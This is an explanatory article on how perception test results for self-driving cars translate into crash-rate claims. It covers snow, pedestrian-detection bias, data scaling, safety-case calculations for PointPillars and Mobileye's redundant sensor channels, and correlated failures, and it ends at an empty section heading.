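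Falling snow still reduced accuracy. When Yang and Bos filtered out the points from snowflakes, accuracy on the Michigan data rose by an average of 6.7 per cent, but the upward trend remained. The trend arose because the cars returned more lidar points in the recordings with heavier snow. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters the laser light back more evenly than glossy paint does, but they have not yet confirmed this physically. In their statistical analysis, the number of points on a car and its distance accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the influence on whether the Michigan cars were detected, while the amount of falling snow accounted for almost none.

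Engineers need to record the weather during each test and also what else changed with it, such as the number of points on each object. An engineer who saw only the scores for light and heavy snow might conclude that these detectors were safe in a blizzard, but the advantage would disappear if the next blizzard arrived before any snow had settled on the cars.

Simulated snow is still useful for training. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) found that adding it to clear-weather lidar scans improved detection in real snow, especially when the training data also included some real snow scans.

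### Children, adults and the mix of the test

A detector can also perform much worse on some people than on others in the same dataset. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled the apparent age, gender and skin tone of pedestrians in 8,311 street images and ran eight existing detectors on the images. They included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults.

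A more accurate detector did not necessarily treat adults and children more equally. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2 per cent of adults but 26.1 per cent of children, five times the rate. PRNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 44.7 per cent of adults and 61.3 per cent of children. Choosing Faster R-CNN would protect both groups better, but its overall miss rate would describe the risk to a child less accurately than PRNet's would.

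Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to size, since children appear smaller in the image and small objects are harder to detect. The detectors may therefore have no particular trouble with children apart from their size. Even so, the vehicle needs to detect a child from the same distance as an adult.

The detectors missed more adults and children at night. The average miss rate for adults rose from 18.8 per cent by day to 37.7 at night, and for children from 41.3 to 63.2. The gap between children and adults was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, but for the same detectors on the combined data it was only 20.1. The percentages imply that about 26 per cent of the adults appeared in night-time images but only 12 per cent of the children, which lowered the children's combined miss rate relative to the adults'.

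The night-time result for children is uncertain because it is based on only about 70 children. For a single detector, a miss rate of 63 per cent in a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. To demonstrate a miss rate of one in a thousand for children at night, a company would need a far larger test set.

Differences by gender and skin tone were much smaller. The detectors missed women slightly more often than men at night (36.6 against 33.2 per cent) and equally often by day. For skin tone, the average difference was 0.4 points and not statistically significant, although three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people somewhat more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites earlier work in which detectors instead recognised light-skinned people more reliably. The study by Li and colleagues does not settle the question, because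 it included only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all from one American dataset.

Detection also depends on a pedestrian's posture and which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the more recent YOLOv12. They found that hiding the lower body, as a parked car does, reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and also performed most evenly across postures.

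### Does more data close the gap?

Training on more data from one place does not reliably improve performance in another. The Waymo version of PointRCNN had about three times as many training scenes as the KITTI version, from three American cities and in varied weather, yet it did almost as badly in Germany as the KITTI version did in America. In the tests by Kotb and colleagues, Waymo had nearly twice as many training images as nuScenes, but StreamPETR averaged 9.5 on unfamiliar datasets after training on Waymo and 12.1 after training on nuScenes. Pretraining on a very large general dataset also has limits, as SAM's score in simulated rain showed.

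Driving companies have published some results on how performance grows with data, but mainly for parts of the software other than perception. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the robotaxi company Waymo, studies models that predict traffic and plan the vehicle's path. It found that the best use of a growing computing budget is to increase the model's size 1.5 times as fast as the dataset's. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) says the report's improvements follow a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data reduces the remaining error by the same proportion. It also cites work by Naumann and colleagues on networks that drive directly from sensor data, in which each doubling added a roughly constant amount to the score. Neither result isolates perception, and performance could improve on average while remaining much worse in rare cases.

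As a simplified model, suppose that the miss rate for each type of pedestrian is proportional to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training examples of that type. In the earlier example of a million people, 500 of them in wheelchairs, the miss rate for wheelchair users is then 2,000^(1/4), or about 6.7, times the rate for everyone else. Collecting 16 times as much data of the same kind would halve both rates but leave their ratio unchanged, and it would require labelling 15 million more people. Labelling 7,500 more wheelchair users would also halve their miss rate.

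The exponent is only an illustration, and real networks transfer some of what they learn from one type of pedestrian to another. But there is some practical evidence that choosing data selectively helps. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a driving study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios improved performance more than adding randomly chosen ones.

More data therefore seems to reduce errors in the conditions it covers, sometimes dramatically, as ten labelled scenes did for PointRCNN. It also seems to leave the remaining errors concentrated in rarer conditions, for which the developer has few examples to train or test on. None of these studies shows a perception model whose error rate no longer depends on its data.

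### What average precision leaves out

A fall in AP can exaggerate the danger. Most of PointRCNN's 73-point loss on Waymo came from boxes of the wrong size. A vehicle approaching a stopped car from behind can stop in time if the box marks the car's rear correctly, even if the box is a metre too short at the front. The same error could matter to a vehicle that is overtaking and needs to know where the car's front is. AP penalises the error equally in both situations. Mao and colleagues observe that it also gives a similar penalty for missing a nearby object and a distant one.

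AP can also hide a problem because it covers all confidence thresholds, and so depends only on the order of the scores, while a vehicle normally runs with a fixed threshold. If fog halved every confidence score and changed nothing else, AP would stay the same. But a planner that ignored every box with a score below 0.5 would lose all the objects it had previously used, because their scores had been between 0.5 and 1.

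## How does a perception score become a claim about crashes?

Average precision (AP) cannot be converted into crashes per kilometre. A claim about crashes requires both the probability that perception fails in a situation where the failure matters and an estimate of how often the vehicle meets that situation. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, combine the two for a deliberately simple vehicle. Salay and colleagues do the same for a real lidar detector, which requires more assumptions.

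### Obstacles met and obstacles missed

The simple vehicle drives at a constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. Several times a second, perception estimates the distance to the nearest object. If an estimate falls below a set threshold, the vehicle brakes fully until it stops. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so perception has several chances to trigger the brakes in time.

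Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop, and brakes whenever perception estimates that an object is less than 60 metres away. Perception produces ten estimates a second, so the vehicle moves 2 metres between estimates and receives ten of them while the object is between 60 and 40 metres away. The vehicle hits the object only if all ten estimates are 60 metres or more.

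The expected number of collisions is then

E[collisions] = P(miss) × E[obstacles],

where P(miss) is the probability that perception fails throughout the approach to a randomly chosen obstacle. P(miss) depends on the sensors and software, and E[obstacles] depends on the roads. Suppose the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If the vehicle meets fewer than 0.01 obstacles per kilometre and misses fewer than 0.001 of them, it has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 collisions per kilometre, which meets the target. The obstacles used to measure P(miss) must, of course, resemble the ones on the road.

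Perception tests usually give an error rate per frame, while P(miss) covers a whole approach. Errors in successive frames are unlikely to be independent, because a dark tyre on dark asphalt that perception overlooks at 60 metres will probably still be hard to see at 58. If each of the ten estimates had a 0.001 probability of being too long, treating the errors as independent would give a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that all ten were too long, which is not credible.

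Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume nothing about how the errors are related. The probability that all ten estimates fail cannot exceed the probability that any particular one fails, so it is at most the smallest of the ten individual probabilities, here 0.001. The bound is exact if the estimates always fail together. The drawback of this caution is that the other nine chances to brake do not lower the bound.

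Engineers don't know in advance which of the ten estimates is the most reliable, and choosing the one with the best test result would favor estimates that were low by chance. But the smallest of ten probabilities is never larger than their average, so engineers can pick one frame at random from each approach and use the overall failure rate. The choice must not depend on the sensor data, because picking only frames in which perception had reported something nearby, for example, would leave out the worst misses.

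To prove that a system is unsafe, the assumption has to favour the system instead. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore treat the errors as independent and allow for one extra estimate at the edge of the braking zone. The two calculations can give very different results. If perception overestimates the distance in half of all frames, the cautious calculation allows up to one collision per 200 km. The favourable one gives 0.5¹¹, or one missed obstacle in 2,048, which is about one collision per 205,000 km. Neither result shows whether this very poor perception model meets the target of one collision per 100,000 km.

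Both limits in the argument come from samples, so either could be wrong. Suppose the method for limiting the obstacle rate gives a wrong limit at most 2 per cent of the time, and the method for limiting the miss rate does so at most 3 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is then at most 5 per cent, so the combined claim has at least 95 per cent confidence, however the two errors are related. If the data sets are independent, this figure rises only to 95.06 per cent.

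This argument has had some influence on practice. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that an annex to ISO 21448 adopted the method.

### Encounters and kilometres

Splitting the claim in two does not by itself reduce the driving required. To show with 95 per cent confidence that perception misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss (−ln(0.05)/0.001 ≈ 2,996). If the vehicle meets one obstacle every 100 km, that takes 300,000 km of natural driving. Testing the vehicle directly against the target of one collision per 100,000 km takes the same distance, driven without a collision.

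The two distances agree for any choice of limits. If p is the limit on the miss rate and λ is the number of obstacles per kilometre, the perception test needs about 3/p encounters. Each takes 1/λ kilometres to find, so the total is about 3/(pλ) kilometres. The direct test would have to rule out a collision rate of pλ, which also takes about 3/(pλ) kilometres.

In practice, the split test takes longer on ordinary roads. Giving each of the two limits half of the permitted 5 per cent error raises the number of encounters to about 3,700. The true obstacle rate must also be below the limit that engineers want to prove. If that rate is one obstacle per 200 km, the 3,700 encounters require 740,000 km of driving.

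Vaicenavicius and colleagues give sample sizes for a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres at 90 per cent confidence. They set both limits at 0.001 and assume the true rates are half that. To have at least an 80 per cent chance of proving each limit, engineers would need 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road on which to count obstacles. The paper calls these amounts practically manageable, but at the assumed rate of one obstacle per 2,000 km, a car would have to cover 32 million km of natural driving to meet 15,922 obstacles. Driving 2.3 million km without a collision would prove the same target directly.

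One way to reduce the driving needed is to gather encounters more densely. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest taking the perception data from designed experiments and the obstacle counts from public data. If engineers placed an obstacle on every kilometre of a test route, 3,000 encounters would take 3,000 km of driving instead of 300,000.

Engineers can also reuse counts of obstacles on a road and recordings of encounters, because both remain valid when the perception software changes. Betschinske and colleagues say that replaying recordings is common in the industry, but that a hardware change, such as moving a sensor, still requires new driving. They found no published method for showing that old recordings remain valid for new hardware.

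The same limits apply to false alarms. Betschinske and colleagues discuss an emergency braking system in which perception sometimes predicts a collision that will not happen, and a separate decision stage brakes for only some of these false predictions. Suppose the limit is one unnecessary braking per 100,000 km, and the engineers hope to show that fewer than 1 in 100 false predictions leads to braking. They must then also show that perception makes fewer than one false prediction per 1,000 km, which takes only about 3,000 km of driving. But to show the 1-in-100 figure, they need 300 false predictions without a braking, which would take 300,000 km to collect at a rate of one per 1,000 km. They could avoid driving that distance by using recordings from an older vehicle, provided they can show that its false predictions resemble the new vehicle's.

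*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes dividing perception itself into a camera system and a separate lidar and radar system. It considers a target of one failure per million hours, which it says would take ten million hours of driving to prove. Each of the two systems, however, may fail once in 10,000 hours, and a fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate that rate in a few months. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the systems fail independently. This is a much stronger assumption than any in the obstacle argument, which multiplies an obstacle rate by the proportion of those obstacles missed and doesn't require independence.

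The amount of driving required also depends on the chosen confidence level, for which ISO 21448 sets no minimum. The standard's example uses 67 per cent, according to Betschinske and colleagues. A test without failures would have to be about four times as long to reach 99 per cent.

### When an error does no harm

In the simple example, every missed obstacle causes a collision and false alarms do no harm. Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge that neither holds for a real vehicle in traffic, where unnecessary braking can injure passengers or cause a collision from behind. ISO 21448 allows for the difference between an error and its consequences with a longer product:

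rate of harm = rate of the hazardous behaviour × P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe).

Suppose society accepts one injury per 10 million km from unnecessary braking. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in one in ten cases of unnecessary braking, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in ten of those cases, and that one in ten of those collisions injures someone. Each probability is conditional on the events before it, so multiplying them gives one injury per 1,000 cases of unnecessary braking. The vehicle can therefore brake unnecessarily at most once per 10,000 km.

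The effect of a perception failure on safety depends on the driving situation. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the same perception failure probability of 1 in 1,000 affected safety more in fast driving on open road than in fast driving through intersections. At low speeds, failures at intersections mattered more. A single failure rate averaged over all driving would not show these differences.

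Exposure can also depend heavily on the automated driving system's own strategic decisions, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). For example, a vehicle that avoids busy roads because its detector performs badly there will meet fewer crowded scenes, so an exposure figure taken from human drivers would be wrong for it.

### Patterns of missed frames

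Salay and colleagues propose the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for the part of a safety case that connects perception tests to the claim about crashes. Its central idea is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash there. For example, if a vehicle is waiting to turn left and its perception misses an oncoming car for long enough, the vehicle turns into the car's path. The same misperception would not fit the pattern if the vehicle were parked.

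For each pattern, the probability of a crash is a product of three terms:

P(crash | situation, misperceptions) × P(misperceptions | situation) × P(situation).

Salay and colleagues call these terms the crash rate, the misperception rate and the exposure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen frame is the last frame of such a situation. Adding the products for all the patterns gives a limit on crashes caused by perception, except those that no listed pattern covers, which need a separate limit. The paper suggests starting from an American list of crash types that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and software may crash in other ways.

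Only the misperception rate changes directly with the perception model. To measure it, testers divide each situation by perception-only conditions, such as lighting, rain, or the colour and shape of the objects. These conditions change how likely perception is to fail without changing how the vehicle needs to move. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), a follow-up to ISCaP, gives road friction as a contrasting example, since it changes how soon a vehicle can stop but not the camera image. Testers weight the misperception rate in each condition by how often that condition holds, as they would with separate miss rates for day and night.

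The final score excludes errors that fit no hazardous pattern, and these can be the majority. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rated objects that detectors had missed in nuScenes by how hard the vehicle would have had to brake for them. Depending on the detector, 70 to 84 per cent of these objects fell in the safe range. About 90 per cent of the missed cars that the measure rated critical were false warnings, because they were outside the vehicle's path.

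### The stopped car, worked through

Salay and colleagues apply ISCaP to PointPillars, a lidar detector, tested on KITTI. Their vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h and encounters a stopped car. The vehicle normally brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, and at most at 2.86. The detector processes ten frames a second, and a tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it for nine frames in a row.

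The researchers first worked out how many missed frames the vehicle can tolerate. In the worst case, the vehicle begins to accelerate about 20 metres from the stopped car because it has lost track of it. Interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is then enough to cause a collision. The tracker compensates for the first nine missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14. A complete stop from 40 km/h takes 55 frames.

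If each frame is missed independently with probability p, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

Σ C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55,

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. To estimate p, the researchers took KITTI frames with a car directly ahead and counted how often PointPillars missed that car. They ignored its errors on all other objects. They used one special perception-only condition, a crowded scene with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and called all other scenes nominal. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval in place of each measured rate.

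| | Nominal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Limit on the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 in 100,000 | 2.06 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 in 100,000 | 8.86 in 100,000 |

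The contributions add up to 9.98 in 100,000, or about one approach in 10,000. The researchers cautiously assumed that every sequence with at least 14 misses ends in a crash, so the crash rate term is 1. They also assumed a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. The vehicle moves 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022 approaches per frame. The final limit is 2.2 crashes in 10 million frames, or about one per 5,000 km, the distance in which the vehicle makes 10,000 approaches.

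At 40 km/h, 5,000 km takes about 125 hours. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* estimates that a human driver causes an injury about once every 50,000 hours. The two figures measure different things, because many low-speed collisions injure nobody and the 5,000 km is a cautious limit for a single type of crash. Still, the limit is much too weak to support a claim that this vehicle is as safe as a human driver.

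Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the misperception rate, although they make up at most 4.3 per cent of scenes. PointPillars missed a slightly smaller share of cars in crowded scenes than in nominal ones, but the upper limit on its miss rate in crowded scenes is high because it rests on only 67 frames, three of which were misses. The calculation magnifies this uncertainty because a crash requires many misses. If the calculation used the measured rates instead of the upper limits, the probability of 14 misses would be about 1 in 10 million in crowded scenes and 6 in 10 million in nominal ones.

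More test data would improve the result without any change to the detector. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate of 0.045, the upper limit on the miss rate would have been about 0.059. The final limit would have been about one crash per 45,000 km, which is nine times better. These tests do not show that the detector has a problem with crowds, so they give no reason to retrain it for them.

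The published limit is also less conservative than it appears. Salay and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation raises the upper limit for crowded scenes from 0.110 to about 0.154. The chance of at least 14 misses then increases from 0.2 per cent to about 3.6 per cent, and the final limit becomes roughly one crash per 300 km.

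The calculation also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, an assumption Salay and colleagues say is unsuitable for unusual-looking cars. If perception always missed the car in either all 55 frames or none, the limit for nominal scenes would be 0.067 per approach, nearly 6,000 times the published figure. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid this assumption, but they also don't account for the many later frames in which a working detector could see a car it had missed.

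The number of misses the vehicle can tolerate matters just as much. Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested a similar stop, lasting 56 frames, by deleting detections from real driving software in a detailed simulator. Their simplified model had predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no crash in 100 runs, 24 caused a crash in 17 per cent of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The model's limit was lower mainly because it assumed that the vehicle would accelerate as hard as possible while the stopped car was missing from its object list.

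If a crash required 24 misses in 56 frames, the crash limit for crowded scenes would fall from 2 in 1,000 to about 1 in a billion, with the same per-frame limit of 0.110 and still assuming independence. A figure this small reflects the independence assumption more than the detector. The number of misses needed to cause a crash also depends on the brakes, the tracker and the planner, so the same perception model with the same test results can have very different crash limits in two vehicles.

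## Which steps of that argument does data dependence weaken?

The limit of one crash per 5,000 km for PointPillars follows from its test results only if the test recordings resemble the road and misses in successive frames are independent. A safety argument that splits perception into separate sensor channels also needs those channels to fail independently. Testing perception on recordings further assumes that the vehicle's own driving doesn't change how often perception fails and that nobody has tampered with the training data. Engineers can defend each of these assumptions, but each is harder to rely on when the model is learned from data.

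### Small changes in the miss rate

Salay and colleagues avoid much of the problem of unrepresentative data by limiting the ODD to the conditions in KITTI, which are clear summer days in a small German city. The recordings represent use within that ODD almost by definition, and the upper confidence limit allows for an unlucky sample. For a wider ODD, they suggest using CV-HAZOP to find conditions that disturb perception. In this method, engineers model the stages of a vision system and work through a list of guide words to find what could go wrong at each stage. Weather records and vehicle sales figures can then supply the frequency of each condition.

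Even so, the result is very sensitive to the miss rate. The table shows the result for different miss rates, with a stopped car every 500 metres and everything else unchanged.

| Miss rate per frame | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | Limit on crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 1.15 in 100,000 | one per 43,000 km |
| 0.110 | 2.06 in 1,000 | one per 240 km |
| 0.134 | 1.2 in 100 | one per 42 km |
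| 0.200 | 20 in 100 | one per 2.5 km |

When the miss rate is near 0.067, a relative increase of 10 per cent nearly triples the chance of 14 misses, and doubling the rate raises that chance about a thousandfold. Li and colleagues found such a doubling in the camera detectors they tested, which missed adults twice as often at night as by day. A lidar detector such as PointPillars doesn't need daylight, but simulated fog cut the AP of another lidar detector, CenterPoint, by a quarter.

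The shift need not affect all driving. Suppose the miss rate is 0.20 in one of every hundred approaches, perhaps because of spray from the road, and 0.067 in the rest. The chance of 14 misses, averaged over all approaches, is then about 2 in 1,000, or 170 times the original figure. But the average miss rate per frame rises only from 0.067 to 0.068. A test that reported only the average would almost certainly not reveal this change, since the margin of error was 0.015 even with 1,479 frames.

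Perception can also be worse in situations where a miss is more dangerous. Salay and colleagues note that poor visibility from rain is more likely when the road is slippery. If visibility is poor in 10 per cent of all driving but in half of the driving on slippery roads, engineers who use the 10 per cent figure for slippery roads will underestimate the contribution of poor visibility there by a factor of five.

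### Misses that come together

Treating misses as independent is reasonable when their cause changes from one frame to the next. Salay and colleagues give the example of falling rain or snow, which can disturb the measured position of an oncoming car differently in each frame. But if the cause is how the car's surface reflects the laser, the error will recur in every frame.

The calculation also has a safety margin if misses are independent, because the tracker loses the car only after nine misses in a row, not after 14 scattered ones. With independent frames and a miss rate of 0.067, such a run would occur in only about one approach in a billion.

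The margin disappears for a car that perception misses in every frame. Suppose one stopped car in 10,000 has a shape or load that the model never recognises. The limit on crash probability per approach then cannot be below 1 in 10,000, about nine times the published limit for nominal scenes, however well the model detects other cars. Yet these cars would raise the average miss rate per frame by only about 0.0001.

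To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cars are of this kind, engineers would need to test about 30,000 different stopped cars and find that none was missed throughout. Even if each of the 1,479 nominal KITTI frames showed a different car, and none of those cars was of this kind, the test could show only that such cars make up fewer than about 1 in 500.

Salay and colleagues suggest a separate formula for unusual cars. To use it, engineers must know which cars are unusual, and that depends on the model's training data. Large pickups are common in the United States and much rarer in Germany, so a pickup could be typical for a detector trained on American roads but unusual for one trained on German roads.

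Engineers can also calculate a limit without the assumption. At a miss rate of 0.067, an approach of 55 frames contains 3.7 misses on average. At most 3.7/14, or 26 per cent, of approaches can therefore contain 14 or more misses, however the misses are related. This limit is valid but too weak to be useful, because it allows a crash every 1.9 km. A useful limit would require counting failures over whole recorded approaches, and each approach of 55 frames gives only one result.

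### Two sensor channels and one product

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, proposes to reduce testing by dividing perception between two channels. It has built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each channel produces a complete description of the surroundings, and a production vehicle would carry both. Mobileye says in *True Redundancy* that showing one channel is accurate enough takes tens of thousands of hours of data, while a vehicle that merges its sensor data before building a description would need hundreds of millions of hours, and as many again for each software update.

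The saving comes from multiplying the two failure rates. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities that each channel misses it. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would then fail together once in 100 million hours. This estimate is cautious in one respect, because it counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous even if each lasts only a second.

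Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence. Their version has three subsystems, each of which decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the vehicle follows the majority. They assume that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, any given pair misses one together with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, and the same limit applies to false alarms, so the majority is wrong with probability at most 6cp². With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, this is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target of one in a billion. The required testing falls from the order of a billion hours to the order of 100,000. (With only two channels, a vehicle that braked whenever either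 one reported an obstacle would be exposed to the false alarms of both.)

At that value of p, meeting the target requires c to be at most about 1.7. This means that when one subsystem misses a danger, each of the others can also miss it in at most about 1 case in 60,000.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In fog, cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report false ones. These are good reasons to expect c to be much lower than for two identical cameras, but they don't show that it is below 1.7, and the paper gives no measured value.

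The requirement is easier to meet with a less demanding target. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask for an overall time between failures at least as long as that of human drivers, and for the elimination of unreasonable risk. The 2017 paper's figure for human driving is one fatal accident per million hours. With that rate as the target, c could be as high as about 1,700, so each of the other subsystems could miss 1 in 60 of the dangers that one subsystem had missed.

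#### What shared causes do to the product

Suppose again that two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, but that 1 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The channels then fail together about once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million.

Such causes can lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion, and to calibration faults that shift the sensors' positions relative to each other while each sensor still appears to work normally. Separate channels protect against some of these faults, but less so if they share a computer or clock. Training data can also be a shared cause. If a company labels each recorded scene once and trains both channels on it, both will lack examples of any vehicle type missing from the recordings.

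The channels can also fail together even when no single fault disables both. Suppose that each channel fails once in 200 hours in heavy rain and once in 20,000 hours otherwise, and that heavy rain occurs in 1 per cent of hours. Each channel's overall rate is still about one failure in 10,000 hours. Even if their failures are independent in any given weather, the channels fail together about once in 4 million hours, 25 times as often as the product of the overall rates implies.

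Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If two systems each fail with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is approximately

ρp + p².

Multiplying the rates is accurate only if ρ is much smaller than p. For p = 1 in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the failures were independent.

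#### Measured correlations

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. The correlation between the two networks' errors was between 0.71 and 0.74 when they learned from the same images, and between 0.57 and 0.66 when they learned from separate images. Different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference, so the training data mattered most in these experiments. In another experiment, the team used views of three-dimensional digits from different directions in place of different sensors. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the saving expected from independent errors.

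The networks in the first experiment were wrong on roughly 9 to 34 per cent of images, and the team warns that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) report a closer test in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table compares the share of objects that both detectors missed with the share expected if they missed objects independently.

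| | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| Objects within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Within 10 metres, the lidar detector found nearly three-quarters of the objects that the camera detector missed, so the second sensor helps. But the two missed the same object 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent, and for cars at all distances the ratio was 1.9. Objects that are far away or mostly hidden are hard for both sensors to detect, which probably explains part of the overlap.

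The closeness of a ratio of 1.8 to the 1.7 that Mobileye's original target allows is misleading, because the maximum possible ratio depends on how often failures occur. When a detector misses 18.7 per cent of objects, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.187, or about 5. For failures with a probability of 1 in 100,000, it can reach 100,000. The figures for objects within 10 metres imply a correlation of about 0.16. If that correlation also held for such rare failures, the ratio would be about 16,000.

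It may well not hold. Cao and colleagues counted misses by research detectors in single frames, while Mobileye counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash. The data from Cao and colleagues show that camera and lidar errors can be related, but not how strongly the rare and dangerous errors are related.

Measuring that relationship directly would take nearly as much data as testing the combined system. If two systems must fail together no more than once in 100 million cases, ρ must be about 1 in 10,000 or less. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, demonstrating this at their least demanding confidence level takes about 270 million observations, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the combined system directly would take about 300 million. Separate testing of the channels therefore saves data only if engineers accept near-independence on other grounds, such as the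 physics of the sensors.

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how much data an intermediate case would need. In their most favourable scenario, proving directly that perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

### When the driving changes what the sensors record

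Mobileye's case for testing perception on recordings begins with the claim that two people who look at a recorded scene will agree on whether a car was ahead, but may disagree on whether the vehicle should have yielded. Perception therefore has a right answer that doesn't depend on what happens next. The company can also collect recordings from customers' driver-assistance systems over billions of miles, far more than a test fleet could cover.

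Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a vehicle's actions might change how it views its surroundings. They define the accuracy of perception for a particular distribution of scenes, which they build from recordings of many human drivers. They acknowledge that recordings made under the automated vehicle's own policy seem more adequate, but say that collecting them would make development impractical. They consider the effect of any reasonable driving policy minor, though they don't report measuring it, and propose to correct for it with data augmentation, which means altering the recorded data (for example, by shifting or tilting an image).

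Even if the error rate per frame stays the same, the probability of missing an obstacle throughout the approach depends on the vehicle's speed as well as its perception. The simple vehicle described earlier, which travels at 20 metres per second and brakes for objects closer than 60 metres, receives ten distance estimates before it is too late to stop. At 22 metres per second, its stopping distance grows from 40 to 48 metres and it receives only about five. At 25 metres per second, it needs more than 60 metres to stop, so even perfect perception would trigger the brakes too late.

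Speed also changes the sensor data. A faster vehicle moves further during each lidar scan, so the software must correct for more movement. CenterPoint was very sensitive to errors in that correction. Harder braking tilts the camera more, which increases the distance error of a network like MonoDepth.

The vehicle's position determines what is hidden from its sensor. Suppose a child is standing 1 metre beyond the far end of a parked car, set back 20 centimetres from the line of the side facing traffic. The sensor first has a clear line of sight to the child from 6 metres away if it passes 1 metre from the side of the parked car, and from 11 metres away if it passes 2 metres from it. Data augmentation can slightly alter the angle of an image, but it can't recover a child who was hidden when the camera recorded the scene.

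Perception errors also affect later perception by changing what the planner does. A vehicle that loses track of a stopped car may accelerate towards it. Human drivers rarely do this, so recordings of their driving will contain few frames of it. Salay and colleagues estimated the miss rate from KITTI frames without separating them by the vehicle's speed or by whether the car ahead was moving, on the grounds that neither affects detection in a single frame. That is plausible for a lidar detector with accurate motion correction, but it is still an assumption, and it matters most when the vehicle is accelerating towards a car it has missed.

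The defence of independent sensors can conflict with the defence of recorded data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that false alarms in heavy fog are less dangerous because the lidar subsystem will make the vehicle drive slowly, so even an unnecessary emergency stop does little harm. But then perception affects how the vehicle drives, which changes the sensor data it later collects. Recordings of people who drove faster in the same fog would not represent this vehicle's data.

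Engineers can check part of the assumption by comparing the speeds, following distances and braking in their recordings with those of the automated vehicle. If these are similar, a perception test on the recordings is probably a good guide to ordinary driving, but a weaker guide to emergencies. Engineers may need to repeat the comparison for a new planner.

### Tampered training data

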